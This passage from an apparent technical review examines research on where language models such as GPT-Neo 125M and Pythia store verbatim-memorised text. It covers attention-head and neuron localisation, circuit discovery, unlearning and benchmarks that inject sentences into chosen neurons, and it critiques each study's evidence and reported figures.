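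Nguyen and colleagues used this to estimate how quickly the models' ability to memorise improves. Suppose that one presentation at step t stores r(t) bits, where r(t) ∝ t^β. A sequence sampled with probability p ∝ 1/k has then accumulated about p · t^(β+1) bits by step t, up to a constant, and the model has memorised it when this total reaches 100. The step at which this happens is n/p ∝ k^(1−α). For the total to be 100 at every rank, the powers of k must cancel:

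−1 + (1 − α)(β + 1) = 0, so β = α / (1 − α)

This gives β of about 2 for the 12-layer models and 6 for the one-layer models, so the amount stored per presentation rises steeply during training. Small errors in α can change these estimates considerably when α is close to 1.

To test the effect directly, the researchers replaced all the sequences with new random ones after 40,000 steps. Accuracy fell to chance but then rose much faster than it had at the start of training, and the largest one-layer model memorised some new sequences after seeing them once. They call this meta-memorisation, because memorising one set of sequences makes the model faster at memorising others.

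The number of copies needed for memorisation therefore depends on what the model has already learned. This also complicates comparisons of where a model stores common and rare text. The model learns common sequences early and rare ones later, after its attention heads have changed, so a difference in where they are stored could come from when they were learned rather than the number of copies.

### Which weights hold the sequences

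Nguyen and colleagues used the one-layer models to separate the roles of attention and the MLP. They gave a model 1,000 sequences it had never seen and recorded the outputs of both parts at 25 positions. They trained a linear classifier, which can only form weighted sums of its inputs, to identify the sequence from each part's outputs. Its accuracy with the attention outputs was over 80 per cent early in training and kept improving, while its accuracy with the MLP outputs stayed well below 50 per cent and later fell.

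The sequences were new, so the attention heads must have been passing on information about the bits in the prompt rather than retrieving stored text. Each head mostly attended to the same positions regardless of how much of the sequence the model had processed, which gave the MLP a fairly stable description of the sequence.

A linear classifier can read information that the model does not use. The researchers therefore copied the model every 50 steps, froze the copy's attention weights and trained only its MLP on new sequences. The copies learned better when the attention outputs identified sequences more clearly. But each copy's MLP also started from different weights, so attention alone might not explain the improvement.

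Their weight-swap test gives more direct evidence about storage. By the end of the run in which they replaced the sequences, the model had forgotten the originals. They combined its final attention weights with the MLP weights saved just before the replacement. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the original sequences better than chance. The old MLP weights therefore contained information about those sequences that the newer attention heads could use.

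The swap does not rule out some storage in attention, because the newer attention weights developed from the old ones and might have kept traces of the original sequences. Nguyen and colleagues do not report results for the opposite hybrid, with old attention weights and a new MLP, which would show whether the old attention weights alone could restore any recall.

The researchers propose that attention identifies the sequence and the MLP stores what comes next. In their simplified mathematical model, attention compresses the prefix into a short vector q, and a separate memory holds a vector v for each stored sequence. Each stored sequence gets a weight proportional to exp(η q·v), where η controls how strongly the best match dominates. The model predicts the next bit by taking a weighted average of the next bits in the stored sequences. This model also learned a second set of sequences faster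 than the first. A version trained to retrieve the right sequence reached similar accuracy on the second set even with its attention frozen. These results show that the proposed division could produce meta-memorisation, but not that transformers work this way, because the researchers built the separate memory into the model.

### How far the results apply to natural text

Other experiments support the importance of the MLP but suggest that attention does more than identify the sequence. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained small transformers on 262,144 random pairs of keys and values. The full model recalled all of them. With the MLP weights frozen at their random starting values, accuracy was 19 per cent. This halved the number of trainable parameters, but the model also stored less per remaining trainable parameter, 1.13 bits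 compared with 2.98 in the full model. Freezing only the weights that determine which positions the model attends to gave 69 per cent accuracy, even though it removed 8 per cent of the trainable parameters.

Random sequences differ from natural text in ways that affect localisation. Each of Nguyen's sequences started at the same position, so an attention head could identify it by always reading the same positions. A licence or quotation can begin anywhere in a document, so attention would need another way to recognise it. Natural text is also partly predictable, which may tie the stored information to general language mechanisms. Nguyen's models had no language ability, so the swap could not test whether the MLP weights that held the sequences were used only for them.

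Another difference is that the swap and the classifier tests used only one-layer models, in which all the attention comes before the MLP. In a deeper model, later attention heads also read the output of earlier MLP layers, so replacing all the MLP weights changes those heads' input as well as any stored text.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested part of the proposed division in Pythia 160M, a 12-layer language model. They continued training from a checkpoint with either the attention or the MLP weights frozen. When a new sequence appeared once in every 10,000 training examples, the model with frozen attention memorised 40 tokens on average, about 80 per cent as many as the fully trainable model. This suggests that the attention already learned from ordinary language was mostly sufficient for memorising new text. But when the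 sequence appeared only once in every 50,000 examples, training either component alone was not enough. Attention may need to adapt more when a sequence is rarer, although what a model can learn with some weights frozen may differ from how it normally stores text.

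## The search for a memorisation head in GPT-Neo 125M

Freezing all the attention weights or all the MLP weights treats each set as a single block. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) looked for a much smaller component and singled out one attention head. They studied GPT-Neo 125M, the smallest of the models that Carlini and colleagues had measured. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They numbered layers and heads from 0, so their "head 2 of layer 1" is the third head in the second layer.

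### The memorised paragraphs and their controls

Stoehr and colleagues started from a sample of the Pile with known duplicate counts. They removed paragraphs containing words such as "copyright", "license" and "href", and those in which fewer than half the tokens were distinct. This left 13,450 paragraphs of 100 tokens, the most common of which has 40,382 copies in the Pile. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each paragraph and counted how many of the next 50 it reproduced before its first error. They used the 442 paragraphs where it reproduced all 50 as the memorised set, and the 12,422 where this count was 10 or less as controls.

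Even after the filtering, the memorised set includes newsletter sign-up forms, a baseball trademark notice and HTML navigation code. Stoehr and colleagues selected the controls by match length alone and do not report matching them on duplicate count or predictability. The memorised paragraphs therefore probably have more copies and more formulaic wording than the controls. Either difference could produce differences inside the network that are unrelated to recitation.

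They began by replacing the prompt's tokens with random ones, one at a time. A single replacement could end a recitation. In one newsletter form, replacing "email" shortened the match by 45 tokens, although the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation. On average, though, a replacement shortened the match by 12.2 tokens for memorised paragraphs and 33.1 for controls. (For the controls, the match must be with the model's own continuation of the intact prompt, since they barely match the corpus.)

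Stoehr and colleagues suggest that memorised text is more firmly "baked" into the model. But a greedy continuation changes as soon as a different token becomes the most probable, which happens easily when several tokens are about equally likely. A predictable passage that the model had never memorised might resist replacements just as well.

### Gradients by layer and component

Stoehr and colleagues next calculated the gradient of the loss on the last 50 tokens with respect to each weight. An attention head has four matrices. The query and key matrices determine which tokens it attends to, the value matrix determines what information it takes from them, and the output matrix writes the result to the residual stream. Each layer has 12 heads and two MLP matrices, which makes 50 components. The researchers scored each component by the largest absolute gradient among its weights and averaged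 the scores over 50 paragraphs.

They describe the gradients of memorised paragraphs as larger in the lower layers. Adding up the layer totals in their appendix shows that this is true only of the proportions:

| Tokens matched | Total, all layers | Layers 0–5 | Layers 6–11 | Share in layers 0–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 (controls) | 53.0 | 15.5 | 37.5 | 29% |
| 11–29 | 27.1 | 10.8 | 16.3 | 40% |
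| 30–49 | 14.3 | 7.7 | 6.6 | 54% |
| 50 (memorised) | 9.7 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 59% |

Memorised paragraphs have smaller gradients than the controls in every layer, but the difference is greatest in the upper layers. Smaller gradients are normal for text that the model predicts well. The lower layers' share of the gradient also rises gradually with match length, so it may reflect how well the model predicts a text rather than a separate mechanism for recitation.

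Stoehr and colleagues then used a contrastive objective, meant to change the memorised text and leave the controls alone. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

objective(θ) = −NLL(memorised; θ) + KL(controls; θ, θ₀)

θ is the current weights and θ₀ the original ones. NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is the loss on the memorised continuation, and the minus sign means training raises it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for the controls have moved from the original model's.

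The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 stood out most in both the plain gradients and those of the contrastive objective. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The KL term is at its minimum of zero at the original weights, so its gradient is also zero. If Stoehr and colleagues calculated the scores before changing any weights, as their description implies, the controls did not correct the scores for general language, and the second ranking would simply repeat the plain gradients for memorised text.

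### Fine-tuning a thousandth of the weights

To test whether the high-gradient weights mattered, Stoehr and colleagues trained only the 0.1 per cent of weights with the largest gradients, for ten steps. They compared this with training all the weights and with training a random 0.1 per cent. They ran an "unlearning" version, which used the contrastive objective, and an "editing" version, which trained the model to replace each memorised continuation with one it had produced after a change to the prompt. The table gives the average match length after training, out of 50 tokens. For the controls, this is the match with the model's original output.

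| Weights trained | Memorised, unlearning | Controls, unlearning | Memorised, editing | Controls, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.9 | 45.1 | 25.7 | 37.6 |
| 0.1%, largest gradients | 26.8 | 45.8 | 33.7 | 38.7 |
| 0.1%, random | 49.8 | 44.9 | 49.8 | 44.9 |

In the unlearning version, training only the selected weights shortened the recitations as much as training the whole model, while training random weights had almost no effect. This is the best evidence in the study that some weights matter much more than others for recitation.

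The control scores do not show that choosing the right weights spared other text, because training randomly chosen weights shortened the controls' match by about 5 tokens, slightly more than targeted unlearning did. After targeted unlearning, the memorised paragraphs still matched for about 27 tokens on average. The count stops at the first error, so the model may have kept much of the text after that point, as it did with the Stanford AI Lab's sonnet.

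Nor does the experiment test head 2 itself, since the selected weights came from the whole model.

### What head 2 attends to

To find out what the head does, Stoehr and colleagues ranked the prompt tokens of each paragraph from rarest to most common in their corpus. They added up the attention from each layer 1 head to each rank over 1,000 paragraphs, measured at the point where the model starts its continuation. Head 2's attention had a correlation of −0.97 with token frequency, the strongest in the layer. In the newsletter form, it attended to "Subscribe", "Washington" and "email", while most of the other heads attended to punctuation and common words.

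They conjecture that the model combines a paragraph's rare words into a signature and uses it to look up the paragraph in its memory. Nguyen and colleagues proposed a similar division for random sequences, in which attention identifies the sequence and the MLP stores what comes next. If the conjecture is right, head 2 helps the model find the text but does not store it.

The correlation is not specific to memorised text. Only 442 paragraphs in the whole collection were memorised, so more than half of the 1,000-paragraph sample was not. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, a 2019 study of translation models, also found a head of this kind in the first layer of every model it examined. In the models trained on film subtitles, this head attended most to the rarest token in 66 per cent of sentences, excluding those made up only of very common words. Rare words reveal a lot about a text's subject,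 so attending to them should help a model predict almost any text.

Ablation would be a more direct test of whether the head is specific to recitation, but Stoehr and colleagues did not ablate it. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) ablated Pythia's attention heads one at a time and recorded how many sequences remained 32-extractable and the loss on control text.

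Head ablations in larger models suggest that recitation involves many heads. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), which covers GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models, pruning different sets of heads reduced memorisation. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) ranks heads by how much their removal affects memorised text from various domains. In OLMo 3 32B, about 1.4 per cent of heads were important in every domain. These may be general recitation heads, or the model may need them for any text. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires comparing memorised text with equally predictable text that the model has not memorised.

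### What the activation patching showed

Stoehr and colleagues also patched activations between memorised paragraphs and versions with one prompt token replaced. They patched at the position of the replaced token and measured the change in loss at the first output token that differed. Patching one component's activation from the altered run into the memorised run changed this loss by less than about 0.1. Patching from the memorised run into the altered run changed it by up to about 0.6. Patching a single component therefore did little to disrupt recitation, though for some components it helped restore it.

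They describe the result inconsistently. When discussing earlier work, they say that patching pointed to different components than the gradients did, but when listing the study's limitations, they say that different methods agree. The activation gradients at the replaced token were large for keys and queries in layer 2, so they also don't clearly support head 2 of layer 1 as the memorisation head.

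The other analyses that single out the head are not independent, because the plain gradients, the contrastive scores and the activation gradients all come from the loss on the same kind of paragraph. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that agreement between a localisation method and an attribution method cannot show that either is correct.

### Why successful unlearning does not locate a memory

The loss is most sensitive to the weights with the largest gradients, so training them should disrupt a recitation efficiently wherever the model stores the text. For example, changing head 2 could stop the model from retrieving a paragraph that a later MLP layer still stores in full. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) similarly distinguishes the components that look up a fact from those that extract it for the answer. If an edit affects only extraction, the fact may still be accessible by another route.

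Editing one component successfully also does not rule out success with others. Stoehr and colleagues cite *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) as the reason for their fine-tuning test. The paper warns that such a test alone does not show whether editing that component was necessary or the best option.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) took a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads and selected the 16 whose outputs best distinguished truthful from false answers. Adding a fixed vector to the outputs of these heads improved the model's answers much more than doing the same at random heads. But when they optimised the edit for each set of heads, the random sets worked about as well as the selected one. They then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and for five of them the edit worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model.

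That experiment tested truthfulness rather than recitation, but it exposes a weakness in the random baseline. Ten training steps on a random 0.1 per cent of the weights left the recitations intact, but a longer or better optimised edit might not have. The comparison shows that the high-gradient weights are easier to use for unlearning. To show that those weights store the text, the researchers would also need evidence that other prompts cannot recover it after unlearning, and that equally strong edits to other weights fail to remove it.

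### Separating the start of a recitation from its continuation

*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) studied the connections between components in the same model. Circuit discovery treats a network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. An edge connects a component to a later one that receives its output. A circuit is the smallest set of edges that accounts for a chosen behaviour. GPT-Neo 125M has about 32,500 edges.

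The researchers split about 16 million Wikipedia passages from the Pile into 50-token prompts and 50-token continuations, and kept the 4,047 whose continuation GPT-Neo 125M reproduced exactly. They then shortened each prompt until the model's output no longer resembled the original continuation, to find the point where one more token makes the model recite the passage instead of writing something new. They used these points to build two sets of prompt pairs.

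The "memorisation decision" pairs concern the start of a recitation. One prompt describes a South Korean fencer. The training text continues with a full stop, but the model predicts "who". The other prompt is a similar sentence about a sprinter, which the model has not memorised but does follow with a full stop. Patching activations from the second run into the first shows which edges can make the model produce the memorised full stop.

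The "branch comparison" pairs concern continuing a recitation. Both prompts begin with the same text, but one adds the next memorised token and the other adds the token the model prefers. For example, after "is a Pakistani", one prompt adds "field", which leads to "hockey", and the other adds "politician".

Patching 32,500 edges separately would take too long, so Lasy and colleagues estimated the effect of each with gradients. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

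(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · mean of ∂L/∂zᵥ over five points between the two inputs

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the two prompts and L is the quantity of interest, such as the score of the memorised token. Averaging over several points helps when the gradient at one point happens to be zero. They then searched for the smallest set of top-scoring edges with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. Faithfulness is the share of the difference between the two runs that patching the circuit reproduces:

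faithfulness = (result with circuit − result on corrupted prompt) / (result on clean prompt − result on corrupted prompt)

This form is for restoring behaviour. The two prompts are swapped when the aim is to disrupt it. The decision circuit had 141 edges, 0.43 per cent of the total, and the smallest branch circuit had 14. Random sets of edges scored close to zero.

The decision circuit also worked on the branch pairs, where patching it cut the share of prompts that produced the memorised token from 97 to 13 per cent. The 14-edge branch circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.41 on the decision pairs. Lasy and colleagues conclude that the components that start a recitation can also maintain it, but components that only maintain it cannot start it. But part of this asymmetry comes from circuit size. A 141-edge branch circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.73 on the decision pairs, though it hardly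 raised the score of the memorised token itself.

They also tested both circuits on branch pairs from other parts of the Pile. The table shows how often the model's top choice was the memorised token. "Disrupt" means patching the circuit with activations from the diverging prompt, and "restore" means the reverse.

| Text | Memorised prompt, unpatched | Disrupt, 14 edges | Disrupt, 141 edges | Diverging prompt, unpatched | Restore, 14 edges | Restore, 141 edges |
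|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 77.6% | 10.2% | 9.3% | 9.9% | 31.5% | 50.0% |
| Enron emails | 86.4% | 20.5% | 3.3% | 19.6% | 22.8% | 51.5% |
| Common Crawl web pages | 90.5% | 4.5% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 23.8% | 47.4% |

Both circuits disrupted recitation in all three kinds of text but restored it only partly. Lasy and colleagues suggest that stopping a recitation may only require promoting other tokens, whereas starting one may depend on mechanisms that vary with the kind of text.

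Disrupting recitation is weak evidence of a recitation circuit, because general damage to the model can also disrupt it. On Common Crawl, patching the 14 edges made the model produce the token from the diverging path in only 18 per cent of cases, compared with 82 per cent when the model ran on the diverging prompt. The patched model therefore produced neither that token nor the memorised one in at least 77 per cent of cases.

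The decision pairs have a different weakness. The activations that make the model choose the memorised token come from a sentence it has not memorised, so they may encode only a general preference for a full stop. Many of the memorised passages are also formulaic biographies of athletes, in which a model could predict "hockey" after "field" without having memorised the passage.

The circuits also depend on how Lasy and colleagues measured and altered the model's behaviour. When they judged the decision circuit by the score of the memorised token alone, rather than its lead over the model's preferred token, the smallest circuit grew from 141 to 3,769 edges. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that circuits found by patching often vary with the dataset, the measure and the prompt pairs. Lasy and colleagues' circuits also performed poorly when they replaced activations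 with zeros or averages instead of values from the paired prompt. They attribute this to activations unlike those that normally occur in the model, but the circuits have still not passed the usual ablation test for dedicated components.

Lasy and colleagues propose that a small trigger circuit controls whether the model recites, while the text is stored across the network. They suggest this would explain why they could stop recitations easily although Stoehr and colleagues found memorised text hard to corrupt. But the two findings do not conflict, because they come from different comparisons. Stoehr and colleagues compared memorised text with controls after changing the prompt, whereas Lasy and colleagues changed activations to compare stopping a recitation with starting one. The proposal about storage also remains untested, since the circuits do not identify which weights hold the text.

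Comparing the circuit for memorised text with one for equally predictable text that the model has not memorised would help show how much of the first circuit is specific to recitation. *Reason to Rote* (2025) makes a related comparison in models that had memorised wrong answers to reasoning problems. The circuit for solving new problems correctly was often contained in the circuit for the memorised answers, which suggests that memorisation in those models built on general ability.

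Neither study of GPT-Neo 125M separates its results by duplicate count. Stoehr and colleagues had the counts and could have compared memorised paragraphs that had few copies with those that had many, but they pooled all the memorised paragraphs. Lasy and colleagues report no counts. They chose the same model to allow comparison, but they do not say whether head 2 of layer 1 belongs to either circuit.

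## Testing localisation methods where the answer is known

Stoehr and colleagues could not check whether their gradients had identified the right part of GPT-Neo 125M, because nobody knows where that model stores a paragraph. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, avoided this problem by writing new text into neurons they had chosen and testing whether five localisation methods could find those neurons. They call this the INJ (injection) benchmark. Their DEL (deletion) benchmark applies the same methods to text that models memorised in ordinary training.

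### Writing a sentence into chosen neurons

Both benchmarks cover only MLP neurons. Each neuron has an output vector, which is a column in the second matrix of its MLP layer. The layer adds this vector to the residual stream in proportion to the neuron's activation. Chang and colleagues took 156 sentences defining things that became prominent in 2021, after the models' training data ended, such as a new coronavirus variant. For each sentence, they made a fresh copy of the model and picked 0.1 or 1 per cent of its neurons at random across all layers. They trained only these neurons' output vectors until the loss on the sentence was below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95 per cent for each correct token.

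A localisation method then scores every neuron for its importance to the sentence. The researchers select the top k per cent in each layer and calculate

recall at k = injected neurons among those selected / all injected neurons

Suppose a network has 10 layers of 1,000 neurons, and a researcher injects a sentence into 10 of the neurons. At k = 0.1, the method selects one neuron per layer, and if 4 of these 10 are among the injected neurons, recall is 40 per cent. At k = 0.5, it selects 50 neurons. If these include 8 of the injected neurons, recall is 80 per cent, but the other 42 were not injected. Random selection would give an average recall of 0.1 per cent at k = 0.1 and 0.5 per cent at k = 0.5.

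### Five ways to rank neurons

Chang and colleagues compared these methods:

- Zero-Out sets one neuron at a time to zero and records how much the loss on the memorised continuation rises.
- Activations multiplies the average size of a neuron's activation on the text by the length of its output vector.
- Integrated Gradients (IG) raises a layer's neurons from zero to their actual values and adds up the gradient of the correct token's probability along the way.
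- Slimming multiplies each neuron by a mask value between 0 and 1, and trains these values so that the model still predicts the text with as few active neurons as possible.
- Hard Concrete works like Slimming, but uses random masks that training pushes towards exactly 0 or 1, so that each neuron is either kept or removed.

The last two come from pruning, which shrinks a network by removing the parts it can do without. Slimming keeps the model's weights fixed and minimises

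loss on the target text + λ · (sum of the mask values)

where λ sets how strongly it favours small masks. Neither term involves any other text, so neurons that serve language in general can also end up on the list.

The methods differ greatly in running time. For one sequence in Pythia 6.9B, Activations took 0.3 seconds, Slimming 12 seconds, Hard Concrete a minute and IG 43 minutes. Zero-Out took 8.5 hours, so Chang and colleagues did not run it on the full set for that model.

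### How many injected neurons the methods found

The table shows recall, in per cent, after injection into 0.1 per cent of the neurons. The first figure in each cell is for k = 0.1 and the second for k = 0.5.

| Method | GPT-2 124M | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4 / 93.7 | 47.5 / 68.0 | 48.5 / 86.7 | 46.4 / 82.3 |
| Slimming | 58.9 / 94.4 | 35.4 / 69.5 | 48.3 / 73.9 | 48.5 / 71.0 |
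| Zero-Out | 54.1 / 90.9 | 14.3 / 31.9 | 16.5 / 26.6 | not run |
| IG | 53.5 / 84.8 | 13.8 / 29.7 | 18.0 / 30.2 | 29.3 / 39.6 |
| Activations | 11.1 / 51.5 | 7.5 / 30.6 | 21.6 / 52.5 | 34.0 / 59.5 |

All five methods did far better than random selection, whose recall equals k. Chang and colleagues think the pruning methods did best because they evaluate many neurons together, whereas the others score each neuron on its own. But even the pruning methods were imprecise. In Pythia 6.9B, about 524 of the 524,288 neurons held the sentence. Hard Concrete at k = 0.5 selected 2,621 neurons, which included about 431 of those 524. When the researchers injected text into 1 per cent of the neurons, Hard Concrete's recall at k = 1 was only 30 to 50 per cent.

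The methods may not have been wrong to miss some of the neurons. Training changed all the chosen output vectors, but the model may not need every one of them to produce the sentence. Recall was higher when fewer neurons had to hold the text, which fits this explanation.

The methods were also biased towards lower layers. When Chang and colleagues ranked all neurons in a single list instead of layer by layer, the methods selected hardly any from the upper layers, although the injected neurons were spread evenly across layers. Hard Concrete's recall in Pythia 6.9B at k = 0.5 dropped from 82.3 to 55.8 per cent. A finding that memorised text is mainly in the lower layers may therefore result from the method's bias.

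### Deleting text the models memorised in training

For DEL, Chang and colleagues collected sequences that the models reproduced almost verbatim. Given 32 tokens, a model had to predict at least 90 per cent of the next 48 tokens correctly when each prediction followed the true preceding text. Its own greedy continuation also had to be within 20 single-character edits of the original. The 32-extractable standard uses a shorter continuation but can require a closer match. The team found 505 sequences for each of two Pythia models. GPT-2 XL's training corpus is not public, so they searched for likely candidates by hand and found 105, including poems, speeches, software licences and postal addresses.

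For each target sequence, the researchers set the top-ranked neurons to zero in every layer except the lowest. They then measured token accuracy on the target and on the other memorised sequences, as well as perplexity on 2,048 ordinary sequences from the Pile.

Measuring accuracy on the other sequences is essential. Suppose a deletion lowers accuracy on the target from 100 to 40 per cent, and on the other sequences from 100 to 45. The deletion is effective, but only 5 of the 60 points lost are specific to the target, so the removed neurons probably handle common words or grammar. A deletion that left the target at 70 per cent and the others at 98 would erase less of the target but be much more selective.

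The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing 0.5 per cent of the neurons in each of these layers. The first figure is for the target and the second for the other memorised sequences.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 / 4.8 | 53.2 / 10.5 | 57.7 / 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 / 6.4 | 45.1 / 7.0 | 48.7 / 11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 / 4.8 | 25.9 / 2.5 | not run |
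| IG | 40.8 / 3.4 | 30.3 / 2.1 | 32.3 / 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 / 4.7 | 25.5 / 6.1 | 26.8 / 8.1 |
| Random | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

Removing the neurons selected by each method damaged the target several times more than the other sequences, so these neurons matter more for the target than for memorised text in general. But they are not dedicated to the target, since removing them also affects ordinary text. In Pythia 6.9B, removing the neurons chosen by Hard Concrete changed perplexity on ordinary text by 0.52, about 10 per cent of its original value, compared with 0.02 for random neurons.

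Chang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the pruning methods erase more of the target and IG does less damage to other sequences. Part of this difference comes from how much each deletion disrupts the model. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 0.1 per cent of neurons with Hard Concrete lowered the target's score by 29.2 points and that of other sequences by 3.8, which is close to IG's result with 0.5 per cent removed. In Pythia 2.8B, though, IG did less damage to other sequences for a similar effect on the target.

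Token accuracy also makes the side effects look milder than exact reproduction would. A drop of 14.7 points means about seven wrong tokens out of 48. If these errors were spread evenly, none of the other sequences would still come out verbatim. The target's score is also hard to interpret, because many of its remaining correct tokens may be ones that any language model would predict. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) compared models with reference models that had seen less of the same text. In its 12 settings, the top 10 per cent of token positions accounted for 30 to 89 per cent of the total gain in log-probability at positions where the model did better than its reference. An average over all tokens can hide changes at these few positions.

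The side effects in GPT-2 XL were concentrated in related texts. Deleting one postal address also damaged others, and the methods could not separate the neurons for the order of the zodiac signs from those for the order of the planets. The methods may be too crude to separate these texts, or the model may store them in the same neurons. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) supports the view that the damage depends partly on the model. With the data and the unlearning algorithms held fixed, models whose stored knowledge overlapped less lost less of the knowledge they were supposed to keep.

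Chang and colleagues also tested whether a single layer holds the text. In GPT-2 XL, removing 0.1 per cent of the neurons in each of 47 layers harmed the target more than removing the same total number from one layer. It also did more harm than removing five times as many from one layer, except in the lowest layers, where deletion damaged all memorised text. They conclude that the model spreads a memorised sequence over many layers, although the greater harm could also come from small disturbances compounding from layer to layer.

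### What finding injected text implies for pretrained text

A high INJ score shows that a method can find most of the relevant neurons if a small set of MLP neurons holds the text, but not that a model stores pretrained text this way. Every method returns the requested number of neurons, even for a passage stored across the whole network. DEL cannot settle how the text is stored either, because it measures what happens after a deletion and has no correct list to compare with.

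The injection also differs from ordinary training. Chang and colleagues trained the chosen neurons on a single sentence, with no other text to preserve their previous functions. In pretraining, the same weights must also help predict billions of other tokens. Poor performance on INJ is more informative than success, because if a method misses most of the neurons in this simple case, there is little reason to trust the neurons it lists for text learned in pretraining.

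Chang and colleagues report that both benchmarks rank the five methods in the same order, and take this as a sign that both measure the same ability, but the rankings agree only approximately. In the two Pythia models, Activations found more of the injected neurons than IG when the sentence was injected into 0.1 per cent of neurons, but IG erased more of the target in the DEL benchmark.

Neither benchmark shows whether the number of copies matters. The Pythia models in DEL were trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, and Chang and colleagues did not count the remaining copies or split their results by count. They still found many near-duplicates among the memorised sequences and kept only the best-memorised version of each. Their examples include a publisher's contact details and a fan forum's welcome message, which probably appear on many pages.

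The GPT-2 XL collection almost certainly contains heavily copied text, such as the MIT License and the opening of Genesis. Deleting neurons also did less damage to other text in this model, where Hard Concrete changed perplexity on ordinary text by only about 1 per cent. This could mean that heavily copied text has more dedicated neurons, but the comparison is too confounded to tell. The models differ, and the hand-picked GPT-2 XL sequences are more varied than those from the automatic search of the Pile, which tends to find templates. Because templates resemble each other, removing the neurons for one is more likely to damage another.

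### Whether the methods agree on memorised labels

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, tested methods that locate memorisation by layer. They trained four 12-layer models further on 12 text classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, after giving 15 per cent of the training examples a wrong label. The models could learn these labels only by memorising them. The researchers compared four methods:

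- Layer swapping replaces layers with those of a model trained on the correct labels.
- Layer retraining resets layers to their values before the task and retrains them on correctly labelled examples.
- Forgetting gradients measure how strongly each layer would have to change for the model to forget the wrong labels.
- Probing trains a classifier on each layer's activations to recognise mislabelled examples, and credits a layer with any improvement over the one below.

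In a control experiment, training on the mislabelled task could change only two of the 12 layers, while training on a second task updated all of them. Swapping and retraining almost always ranked one of the correct layers first. Gradients and probing did so just over 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing, and in Pythia the gradients were barely better than chance. Dankers and Titov caution that the near-perfect scores may not hold in normal training, because swapping and retraining work on whole layers and the experiment also restricted training to whole layers. INJ has the same weakness, since it injects text into whole neurons and all five methods score whole neurons.

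When every layer could change, swapping and retraining agreed strongly with each other, and gradients agreed fairly well with both. Probing gave more weight to the upper layers and agreed less well with the other methods. Replacing any single layer usually undid less than 15 per cent of the memorisation. For the two tasks that Dankers and Titov examined most closely, undoing all of it required changing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. Lower layers generally mattered more, but this varied by task, and in a 24-layer model the middle layers mattered most.

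The methods that located the memorised labels when training confined them to two layers found no such confinement when training was unrestricted. This is a good reason not to treat success on INJ as evidence about how models store pretrained text. However, a wrong label is much simpler than a passage. Dankers and Titov also analysed the mislabelled examples as a group, so the memorisation of individual examples may be more concentrated.

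### Later uses of the tests

*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) used Chang's five methods to remove memorised text and found that methods that select individual weights reduced memorisation more. One of the weight-level methods, BalancedSubnet, is designed to avoid weights that the model also uses for other text, which addresses the omission in Slimming's objective. INJ and DEL also leave out attention heads, but pruning heads cut verbatim reproduction by 44 to 94 per cent in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*. A search restricted to MLP neurons can therefore miss much of what recitation depends on.

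*LACUNA*, on which Dankers also worked, improves on INJ by mixing the injected text with ordinary training data. The researchers trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on details of invented people, such as phone numbers and driving licences. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5 per cent of the weights, excluding a few parts of the model such as the last two layers. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any weights. General test scores stayed close to those of the original models.

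Existing unlearning methods stopped these models from giving the details, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple gradient method given the correct weights removed the details more thoroughly and withstood these attacks better. The training data contained more than a million tokens per person on average, so the details are closer to heavily repeated text than to a passage seen once. But the experiment fixed the storage location in advance, and an ordinary model may have no comparable set of weights for an unlearning method to find.

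## Inserting new sequences into Pythia's training

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts inserted new text into Pythia's training at chosen rates and compared the resulting model with one trained without that text. They conclude that verbatim memorisation is so intertwined with general language ability that it will be very difficult to remove without damaging that ability.

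### Two models from one checkpoint

The researchers took a Pythia checkpoint and trained two copies of it further. The control model continued with the original training data. The treatment model received the same data in the same order, except that a new sequence replaced some of the original text at regular intervals. If the treatment model reproduces the sequence and the control model does not, the inserted copies are almost certainly the cause. This approximates the comparison that counterfactual memorisation requires, and it takes little compute. Training the 160-million-parameter model on another million examples took about three hours on one graphics processor.

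The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights, keeps running averages of past gradients. A fresh optimiser has none, so the first few batches would change the model too much. In most experiments, the researchers first ran the optimiser on a million examples to build up these averages.

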